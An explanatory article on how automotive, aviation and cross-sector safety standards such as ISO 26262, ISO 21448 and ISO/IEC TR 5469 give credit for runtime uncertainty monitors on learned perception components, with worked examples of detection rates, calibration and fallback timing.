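# How safety standards credit runtime uncertainty monitoring of learned components

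## What is a runtime uncertainty monitor, and what does it mean for a standard to credit it?

A runtime monitor is a function that checks a machine-learning component while the surrounding system operates and can trigger a response when something looks wrong. Engineers want them because a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network) can be wrong without giving any sign. Some monitors check the component's inputs and others check its outputs. A runtime uncertainty monitor uses an uncertainty estimate, a number that accompanies an output and indicates how likely the output is to be wrong or how far off it may be.

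Before a car or an aircraft system goes into service, its developer has to argue, often to an outside assessor or a regulator, that it is acceptably safe. Safety standards set out what this argument needs. A monitor adds to development costs, uses computing time, and will sometimes stop the system unnecessarily, so the developer wants to know how much it helps the argument. Safety engineers speak of "taking credit" for a measure, and credit here means any benefit a standard gives a developer for having the monitor.

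A self-driving car is travelling through a town at dusk at 50 km/h. Its camera feeds a neural network, which returns a list of objects: two parked cars, a cyclist and a traffic light. The list omits a pedestrian in a dark coat who is stepping off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The camera and processor are working, and the list arrives on time and in the right format. The planning software has only the list to go on, so it holds the car's speed. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that the component delivers without any error signal.

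Engineers cannot eliminate such failures through training. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the errors to ambiguous images in low light or bad weather, gaps in the training data, a bias towards common cases, and human labelling mistakes. It concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that system designers must plan for that. Many of the errors do no harm, so a monitor's value lies in catching the hazardous ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, contrasts a missed pedestrian with a tree that the network mistakes for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour at all.

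A miss is especially awkward for an uncertainty estimate. An object detector typically scores many candidate objects and drops those below a threshold. The pedestrian may have been a candidate with a score of 0.2, in which case there was some sign of uncertainty but the software discarded it. Or the network may never have proposed a candidate there, leaving no score to monitor.

### What a monitor can check

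An input monitor compares each image with the conditions for which the developer built the component. One version checks the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developer specified for using the system. If the ODD is daylight only, a light sensor can detect dusk, when the car should already have declined to drive. Another version checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Engineers can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds an image, on the training images. At runtime, a large rebuilding error suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

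Both versions leave gaps. The ODD check may rely on a learned component, such as one that recognises fog, which makes its own errors. According to Ferreira and colleagues, simple image statistics are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not new kinds of object. Learned novelty detectors are better at detecting new objects but still unreliable. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features its training task required, so it can mistake a new object that differs in other ways for a familiar one.

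A more basic problem is that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily one the network gets wrong. A network handles many odd images correctly and makes mistakes on ordinary ones, so Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. For example, a person in a dark coat at dusk may be well inside both the ODD and the training distribution. If the network misses that person, an input monitor can work as designed and still pass the image, and the car will keep driving.

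The second option is to monitor the component's own uncertainty. Softmax confidence is the score a classifier produces by rescaling its raw outputs so that they are positive and add up to one. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks that process the same image, and their disagreement is the uncertainty estimate. Dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with a random part of its units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the answers as the estimate.

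Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation, but rescaling a network's outputs to look like probabilities doesn't make them accurate, and they are often too high. Ensembles and dropout sampling need several passes through a network for each image, which may take too long for a computer in a moving car. Ferreira and colleagues write that a good monitor needs, in principle, only a clear picture of the model's uncertainty. But they found that provably accurate methods were too slow for real-time use, and that approximations were either still too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. They expected this to change quickly. Some monitors compare activity in the network's hidden layers with patterns from training, but the survey found no agreement on which layers to use.

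A monitor on the output checks whether the results stay within expected bounds. For example, a pedestrian should not appear and disappear from one video frame to the next, and a box around a person should have a plausible size for its place in the image. If the network found a pedestrian at 40 metres and lost them at 30, a check across frames would detect the loss. If the network never found them, the list of objects is consistent and only another source can help, such as a second camera or a lidar (a laser scanner) that registers something upright at the kerb. Researchers have tried both, and one group used disagreement between two cameras to look for missed objects. Such cross-checks suit questions of geometry but are little help in deciding what kind of thing an object is.

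### From alarm to fallback

A monitor's alarm protects people only if it leads to a safe response, called the fallback, such as a backup function, a handover to a person or a controlled stop.

At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. With firm braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) it needs about 12 metres to stop. The pedestrian is 30 metres away, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for the monitor to raise the alarm, the software to decide and the brakes to take effect. At ten frames a second, a monitor that waits for ten suspicious frames in a row uses about one second of that time. A detection rate meant to measure safety should therefore be the share of the component's hazardous errors that the monitor flags *in time for a safe response*, so a correct alarm eight metres from the pedestrian counts as a failure.

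Choosing a fallback is hard. Ferreira and colleagues describe the standard solution as switching to a simpler controller that does not use the faulty component, but note that such a controller often does not exist for camera perception. Developers instead fall back on the human driver or on emergency braking. A handover is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and a sudden stop may be dangerous on a motorway. Ferreira and colleagues think the problem deserves more research.

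Milder responses can come earlier. The National Academies suggest that when a vision system cannot identify something far ahead, the vehicle can slow down, turn up its headlights or leave a wide margin. Slowing to 30 km/h lets the same car stop in a little over four metres, with about three seconds to spare instead of 1.3.

Developers don't make a system react to every doubt because the monitor also flags some acceptable outputs. The share of acceptable outputs it flags is the false alarm rate. Research papers often report the detection rate at the threshold where the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so at that threshold the monitor would flag up to 1,800 good frames an hour. The flags would come in clusters, making the number of separate alarms smaller, but a vehicle still couldn't brake for all of them. Raising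 the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more hazardous errors through, so a detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate.

### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, and calibration

An uncertainty estimate can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or data, as when the training set held few people in dark coats at dusk. Aleatory uncertainty (many machine-learning authors write "aleatoric") comes from randomness in the data itself, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels. The two need different remedies. More pictures taken at dusk will reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they will not help when a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera. For that, the developer needs another sensor, or a car that slows down beside parked vans.

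The National Academies recommend estimating epistemic uncertainty with ensembles or Bayesian methods, which use a range of possible networks instead of one. They treat a classifier's output probabilities as estimates of aleatory uncertainty. This probably partly explains why softmax confidence is weak on unfamiliar images. The score can reflect the blur in a kind of image that was common in training, but it doesn't measure whether an image falls outside the training data.

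Either sort of estimate is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct outputs. In the National Academies' example, a component predicts a set of places a pedestrian may be heading and gives a probability of 0.99 that the true destination is among them. The component is well calibrated if the set contains the true destination 99% of the time.

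Suppose the car's detector reports 1,000 objects, each with a confidence of 0.95. If the detector is well calibrated, about 950 of them exist. An engineer checks the recordings and finds that only 820 do. The detector made 180 errors when its confidence scores implied about 50, so a risk estimate based on those scores would have understated the number of errors by a factor of 3.6.

An average can also hide poor calibration in some conditions. Suppose a larger test has 10,000 reports, again scored 0.95 each, and the detector is right in 8,730 of 9,000 cases by day (97%) and 770 of 1,000 at dusk (77%). The total is 9,500 out of 10,000, so the calibration looks perfect, even though almost one in four dusk reports is false. Calibration alone also does not make a monitor. This detector gives every report the same score, so no threshold on that score can separate correct reports from false ones.

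The missed pedestrian appears in none of these figures, because calibration over reported objects measures only how often a report is false. To learn about misses, the engineer needs recordings in which someone has independently marked every person, and an uncertainty estimate that covers the parts of the scene where the network reported nothing.

The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must resemble the inputs the component will receive after deployment. Nobody can fully check that beforehand. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a 2023 paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, calls the remaining doubt "assurance uncertainty", meaning a lack of confidence in the evidence or reasoning of the safety argument. A monitor may reduce the danger from a doubtful output, but the safety argument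 then also depends on the monitor, which the developer must vouch for as well.

### Four kinds of credit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has counted all the safety measures. A monitor can figure in the safety case and the assessment of residual risk in four ways. These differ greatly in their value to a developer, though people often group them under a phrase like "the standard recognises runtime monitoring".

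1. Requirement. The developer must fit a monitor. "Credit" is a generous word for this, since the developer gains only compliance. A car without the monitor fails the assessment, and a car with it has nothing to subtract from any risk figure.

2. Evidence credit. The assessor accepts the monitor's existence, design and tests as support for a claim in the safety case. For the camera network the claim might be that the car responds safely when perception degrades at dusk. The monitor makes the claim more believable, but no number has to change.

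3. Rate credit. The developer may use the monitor to lower the estimated rate of hazardous behaviour. This takes arithmetic. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path once in 1,000 hours, the monitor flags 90% of those misses in time, and the fallback succeeds in 95% of the flagged cases. The combination deals with 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the misses and leaves 14.5%, about one in 6,900 hours. The false alarms belong in the sum as well. If the car makes a needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one such stop in 200 endangers the driver behind, that adds one dangerous event in 20,000 hours. The total is about one in 5,100 hours. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% has cut the danger roughly fivefold, where a quick reading of the 90% would have suggested tenfold. (All the figures are invented.) Engineers already do a related sum for hardware, using diagnostic coverage,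 the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control.

4. Assurance-level credit. An assurance level is the graded rigour that a standard demands in development, such as the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in cars or the Development Assurance Level (DAL) in aircraft. Here the developer builds the monitor and the braking function to a high level and may, in exchange, develop the camera network to a lower one.

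Assurance-level credit is the most valuable of the four to a developer, because high levels are expensive and nobody knows quite how to meet them with a neural network. It is also the riskiest to grant, because the developer skips some of the work on the network in reliance on the monitor. If the monitor turns out to be weak, that work is missing too, whereas with evidence credit the rest of the safety case still holds.

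An assessor can give rate credit without assurance-level credit, or the reverse. For example, an assessor might accept that the monitor makes hazardous events five times rarer and still require full rigour for the network. Another might accept a lower assurance level for the network because of the architecture, without asking for a measured detection rate.

### The documents and their status in late 2026

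None of the ISO, UL or industry documents is law by itself. A voluntary standard binds a company when a regulator, statute or contract refers to it. But a carmaker that ignored the main standards would find it hard to defend itself in court after an accident.

For road vehicles, the standard that best fits the missed pedestrian is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. ISO 26262, the functional safety series for cars, covers ordinary faults. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and has registered a second edition, still at an early stage, to replace it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in production vehicles and focuses on machine learning.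 It is a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter document than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, after dropping two preliminary projects to revise it.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, built it around the safety case. An SAE paper, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for the higher levels of driving automation and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

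In aviation, the main source is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper, Issue 02, which gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not "definitive or detailed guidance", and lets applicants use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. In June 2026, EASA published a Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments on it until 12 August.

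EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), contains draft specifications on AI trustworthiness written in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

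Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a companion standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's work programme had given the end of 2026.

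ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a technical report that applies across sectors. Its scope includes using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI system controls, which is one way to build a monitor and its fallback. A more formal specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026.

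| Document | Issuer | Sector | Date | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | ISO | Road vehicles | June 2022 | Standard | Current; revision under way |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Road vehicles | December 2024 | Specification | Current; marked for revision |
| UL 4600, edition 3 | UL Standards & Engagement | Autonomous vehicles | March 2023 | Standard | Current edition |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | EASA | Aviation | March 2024 | Guidance | Usable until rules exist |
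| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | Aviation | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Comments closed August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Aviation | November 2025 | Proposed rule | Responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | SAE International and EUROCAE | Aviation | Target: 2026 | Draft standard | Draft went to consultation August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/IEC | All sectors | 2024 | Technical report | Published |
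| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | ISO/IEC | All sectors | None yet | Draft specification | Committee draft; voting closed April 2026 |

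## How do functional safety standards credit failure detection, and does the rule reach learned components?

Rate credit has long been used for hardware, under rules set by two functional safety standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Both let a developer add a check for hardware failures, called a safety mechanism, and then count fewer of those failures as dangerous.

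### The rule for hardware

The size of the credit depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of the failure rate that the mechanism catches, which the standards grade as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The formula is:

residual failure rate = failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Suppose a memory chip in the self-driving car's camera computer has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, written as 100 FIT ("failures in time"). A mechanism with low coverage leaves 40 FIT, one with medium coverage leaves 10, and one with high coverage leaves 1.

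An engineer can defend a figure like 99% because memory chips fail in a fairly small number of known ways, such as a flipped bit, a stuck bit or a broken address line. A parity bit, which records whether a stored word has an odd or even number of ones, reveals a single flipped bit but misses two flips in the same word. A typical error-correcting code repairs one flip and detects two. The engineer can use the rate of each kind of failure to estimate the coverage before anyone builds the car.

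The coverage a car needs depends on the ASIL. Developers determine the level by rating how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). A fault that makes a driverless car hit a pedestrian in town would probably get the worst rating on all three, which gives ASIL D. Most low-risk combinations get the label QM, for "quality management", instead of an ASIL.

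Higher ASILs bring numerical limits on hardware failure rates and fault coverage, as Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*. Engineering guides to ISO 26262 commonly give these values:

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Hazardous hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
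| B (recommended) | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot lead directly to the hazard, because the failure is harmless or a safety mechanism covers it. The latent-fault metric deals with faults that cause no harm on their own but stay hidden, such as a broken checking circuit that will miss the next memory error.

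Suppose the camera computer consists of the memory chip (100 FIT), a processor (50 FIT) and a power supply (50 FIT), and any failure could make the car miss a pedestrian. The mechanisms cover 99% of memory failures, 90% of processor failures and 60% of power failures. That leaves 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 FIT uncovered out of 200, so the single-point fault metric is 87%, too low even for ASIL B. The hourly rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ would be acceptable for ASIL C, but a low failure rate does not compensate for low coverage. With 99% coverage of all three parts, 2 FIT would remain and the metric would reach the 99% that ASIL D requires.

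Detection and reaction must also both finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to the earliest possible hazardous event if no mechanism responds. ISO 26262 has no single figure for this interval because it depends on the hazard. In the example of the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car had 1.3 seconds, so a mechanism that takes two seconds deserves no credit there.

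The same discipline suits monitors of learned components. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, calls for developers to specify the signal, its update rate, the alarm threshold, and the required response with its deadline for each monitored condition. It also lists stale information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts as ways monitors can fail, and calls for developers to specify what happens when they do. This concern with monitor failure resembles the one behind the latent-fault metric.

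### Why the rule does not carry over to a trained network

The pedestrian could vanish from the car's list of objects in at least two ways. A stray particle might flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so that the network misses a person it would otherwise have detected. Or the memory might be intact, and the network misses the person because its training set had too few people in dark coats at dusk. The planning software receives the same list in both cases. An error-correcting code detects the flipped bit but not the second failure, because the memory contains no error.

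The flipped bit is a random hardware failure, so diagnostic coverage applies to it. Missing the person in the dark coat is a systematic failure, which IEC 61508 defines as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or a similar factor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats this wording. Replacing the chip won't fix the failure, because the developer needs new training data or a different network. Until then, every car with the same network is liable to miss the same person in the same light.

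Conventional software fails systematically too, and ISO 26262 sets no failure-rate target for it. According to Scholz and colleagues, the standard instead prescribes development and verification methods that depend on the ASIL, such as coding guidelines, static analysis (examining code without running it) and fault injection. A check for software bugs can't be credited with coverage the way a memory check can, because the formula multiplies a failure rate and software doesn't have one.

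Scholz and colleagues describe a motor controller in which a neural network replaces the rotor position sensor by estimating the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. The network runs on a microcontroller that meets ASIL D. ISO 26262 covers that chip and the conventional software around the network, but they note that the standard does not address failures of the model itself, such as those caused by inadequate data.

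A developer could still measure an error rate for the network, but it would depend on what the camera sees. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk, and that the monitor flags 95% of the daytime misses and 50% of those at dusk. In summer, 5% of pedestrians appear at dusk. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, the network misses 145 and the monitor flags about 115 of those misses, or 79%. In winter, 30% appear at dusk, so the network misses 370 and the monitor flags about 216, or 59%. The number of pedestrians missed without an alarm rises from about 30 to about 150, although nobody has changed the network or the monitor.

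Hardware failure rates also vary with conditions such as temperature. But engineers know most of these conditions and can measure them, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features of a street scene that might cause a network to make errors.

ISO 26262 may not require a safety mechanism for a learned component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this failure QM because the driver remains responsible, so it required no safe state. A parallel analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. If the developer had relied only on the ISO 26262 analysis, it would not have scrutinised the learned component.

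### AI in safety functions under ISO/IEC TR 5469

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points to an entry in the software part of IEC 61508 that marks AI as "not recommended" from Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2 upwards, on a scale of 1 to 4, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. The paper applies the entry to AI in general, but the entry's title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests that it covers only the use of AI to correct faults.

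TR 5469 was meant to provide more useful guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's classification scheme, which is an example rather than a requirement, sorts each use of AI by its role in the system and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The usage levels below are the roles, with examples from the self-driving car added for illustration.

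| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network whose object list triggers braking |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automated decisions, such as diagnostics | A learned monitor that reports the network's uncertainty |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that helps design the braking function |
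| B2 | Used only in development, where the function cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps design a warning light |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids busy crossings, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated from it, with no effect on it | A voice assistant |

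The technology classes run from I to III. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are insufficient, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no suitable methods are known. One component can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. When the report was written, no adequate set of properties and methods was known for Class III technology at any usage level except D.

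Under this scheme, a learned monitor's level may depend on whether the developer claims credit for it. Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A monitor might fit there as long as the safety case doesn't depend on it. If the developer uses the monitor to lower the assessed risk, its failure becomes critical, and it looks more like a level A2 diagnostic, or A1 if it can trigger the brakes by itself. A note in TR 5469 adds that the evaluation of a diagnostic can change according to whether it is critical to safety or a minor contributor.

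KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objected in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the draft scheme's usage levels leave out the actual risk from the whole system and its application. The networks in a slow warehouse cart and a motorway truck could both be A1. KAN also noted that the technology class depends only on compliance with present or future functional safety standards, and that opinions on this criterion differ. Since the mature standards barely address AI, a poor class may partly reflect gaps in the standards.

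### Supervision by conventional functions

TR 5469 emphasises the surrounding architecture more than perfecting the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises three patterns from the draft, all of which also appear in the published report.

The simplest pattern is a backup, in which a monitor detects a dangerous condition and switches to a conventional function, which may only cut the power. Another pattern is a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions. In a car, a conventional program might cap the speed so that the car can always stop within the distance that a lidar shows to be clear. If neither pattern is feasible, the developer can combine the outputs of several learned components by voting. The components should preferably have different training data, teams and sensors so that they are less likely to share errors.

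According to TR 5469, supervising an AI with simple bounds can restrict it so tightly that it ends up imitating the limiter, and the developer loses the benefit of using AI. A moving car also can't stop the instant a supervisor intervenes, so the supervisor has to keep it in states from which the conventional controller can still reach safety. TR 5469 recommends using methods from control theory to identify those states.

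A conventional supervisor is appealing because engineers can assure it under existing standards. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses this approach. Its AI system improves operators' awareness of the situation, while a conventional safety controller runs an independent emergency shutdown that provides the safety function. The designers put the AI at usage level D, where existing risk-reduction measures are enough. Because the shutdown doesn't rely on the AI, the AI needs no failure rate, and a better uncertainty estimate gets no credit in the assessment of the shutdown.

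This is harder to do in a car. A shutdown system can react to a gas sensor, but few conventional programs can recognise a pedestrian. A lidar-based brake might stop for anything upright in the road. If it worked well enough to support the whole safety claim, the camera network would be a comfort feature. If not, the safety case would still depend on the network, so the monitor would still be relevant.

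TR 5469 allows the monitor in a backup design to be conventional or learned, but a learned monitor needs an argument for its independence from the main component. The developer should consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how different monitors perform in benchmarks, and which interventions would prevent the hazard. TR 5469 warns of silent failures and notes the need for careful calibration. It also mentions "uncertainty wrappers", which assess the quality of a model's decisions for use by an automatic function or a person. Its clause on detection mechanisms sets no minimum detection rate and has no equivalent of the 60, 90 and 99% grades.

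An annex discusses how each software technique in IEC 61508 might apply to AI. One is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions to preserve the important ones. The annex suggests using it when the certainty of an AI output falls, which nearly describes an uncertainty monitor with a fallback. This could support evidence credit, since an assessor would recognise the technique. But the annex is about Class I elements, and a deep network will seldom qualify as one.

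### The next generation of standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 remains current, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set requirements on the same subject. According to ISO/IEC's abstracts, Part 1 will set requirements on methods and architectures for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. Part 2 will give guidance on the same three uses, and developers are meant to apply both parts together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Neither abstract mentions a coverage figure for monitors.

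Both the ISO/IEC committee for AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 list Part 3, the volume of examples, in their work programmes. Egawa and Mariani report that the experts who wrote the earlier TR 5469 also worked in liaison with the maintenance team for IEC 61508's software part.

That cooperation may affect the next edition of IEC 61508. TR 5469 describes the entry on AI fault correction as under review for future editions, in line with the work of the ISO/IEC group on AI. The review could remove the "not recommended" label, but that alone would not give monitors any credit. Even less is public about the next edition of ISO 26262. For now, carmakers have to use ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for the errors of a trained network.

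### Could a detection rate count as coverage?

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that the runtime monitor in its FAME framework already qualifies as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism. The monitor checks a learned component against formal specifications during operation and moves the system to a safe state when the component fails. A log lets an assessor trace the monitor's verdict back to a safety goal. The paper calls this a "clear, defensible, and auditable path" to certification.

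There are good reasons to compare the monitor to a memory check. Both find an error and trigger a response before a deadline, and a pedestrian is equally safe whether the error came from a flipped bit or a gap in the training data. The hardware figures are also less precise than they look, since three grades cover many different mechanisms. A detection rate measured on thousands of real errors might be better evidence than a grade.

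Functional safety guidance also allows some statistical evidence about learned components. Under TR 5469, developers can derive acceptable failure rates for an AI function from the goals for the whole system, if they justify those rates. They can also calculate a statistical confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs. According to the report, this information is meant to help justify Class II and Class III technology, where conventional methods are weakest.

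That calculation assumes that the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in operation. In the invented example above, a test with the summer mix of pedestrians would have given a detection rate of 79%, but the rate in winter would have been 59%. TR 5469 also advises testers to add extra examples of rare, high-impact events. These help find dangerous errors, but they make the test set less like real driving conditions, so engineers have to reweight the results before using them as a rate.

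The difficulty is greater for monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies point out that collecting test data for them is paradoxical, because once engineers have examples of a new kind of object, they usually want to train the network on them, and then the objects are no longer new. Engineers can hold some examples back and measure how many the monitor finds, or vary the number of novelties used in training and extrapolate the trend. Both estimates are valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which the National Academies conclude nobody can test before deployment. Memory checks don't face this problem because future bit flips will be much like past ones.

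The argument for FAME also skips a step. ISO 26262 can govern how developers build the monitor and the hardware it runs on, but it has no failure rate for the errors a network makes because of its training. Without that rate, the standard has no figure for even an excellent monitor to reduce. The developer has to supply both the network's error rate and the monitor's detection rate, and justify them together.

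A cautious developer could do this with the worst tested condition instead of an average. At dusk, the example network missed one pedestrian in 100 and the monitor flagged half of the misses, so one pedestrian in 200 was missed without being flagged. If the measured rates are right, that figure is an upper limit for any mix of day and dusk. The actual summer figure was about one in 3,400, so the limit overstates the summer rate by a factor of 17. It also covers only the tested conditions, and fog or a person in a carnival costume could be worse than dusk.

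## What does ISO 21448 accept as evidence that a monitor reduces risk?

ISO 21448 covers the case that ISO 26262 leaves open, in which nothing is broken but the network still misses a person in a dark coat. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) lists causes such as an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varied conditions, and notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO concedes that these shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but they need their own measures because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

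ISO sells the full text of ISO 21448 but publishes the introduction, scope and definitions for free. Two papers analyze the rest in detail. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) is from the German Aerospace Center. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) is from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental.

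ISO 21448 has few firm requirements. Putze and colleagues found that the word "shall" appears only in the objectives of each clause, which they describe as abstract, and that the clauses on risk do not require developers to quantify it. The standard still carries legal weight. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in it, and a German regulation on autonomous vehicles treats compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

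### Known and unknown scenarios

A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. For the car in town, the triggering condition is a person in a dark coat at dusk. The network's weakness is always present, but it contributes to hazardous behaviour only when such a person appears.

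ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crossing in daylight | Area 2: a dark coat at dusk, after testers have found the problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival costume that nobody tested but the network recognises | Area 3: a carnival costume that nobody tested and the network misses |

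Developers try to find Area 3 scenarios, which moves them into Area 2, and then to change the system so that the scenarios move into Area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that searches for Area 3 scenarios in simulation. AI agents generate layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and the framework flags any layout in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary. Engineers then develop a mitigation.

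### A monitor's route through the process

Suppose testers find that the network misses one pedestrian in 100 at dusk. The developer first decides whether the resulting behaviour falls under the standard. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard excludes it only if each hazard it could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Driving into a pedestrian is neither, so the behaviour falls under the standard.

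The next step is to set an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk and might be one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. According to Putze and colleagues, the car's response to a triggering condition is acceptable if the residual risk is below this criterion and the developer knows of no scenario that would expose particular road users to unreasonable risk. The second condition matters for monitors because a car with a low average risk could still fail if it endangers people in dark clothing, and a monitor that catches only missed detections in daytime would not help.

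If the response is unacceptable, the developer makes what the standard calls a functional modification. The headings of the relevant clause include system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority, and a monitor could contribute to each. For example, a high uncertainty estimate could make the car slow down, a light sensor could keep it from driving itself after sunset, or an alarm could ask a driver to take over. ISO's definition of a fallback allows for this, since the trigger can be the "detection of a functional insufficiency" as well as a failure. The developer could instead retrain the network on more pictures taken at dusk, without fitting a monitor.

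Once the monitor is added to the specification, the process starts again with the monitor as part of the system under analysis. Monitors can fail too. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway assistant steers the car while a camera is used to detect an inattentive driver. One triggering condition makes the assistant steer wrongly, and another makes the camera miss the driver's inattention. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. The situation may be worse with an uncertainty monitor, because a single condition such as dusk could make both the network and the monitor fail.

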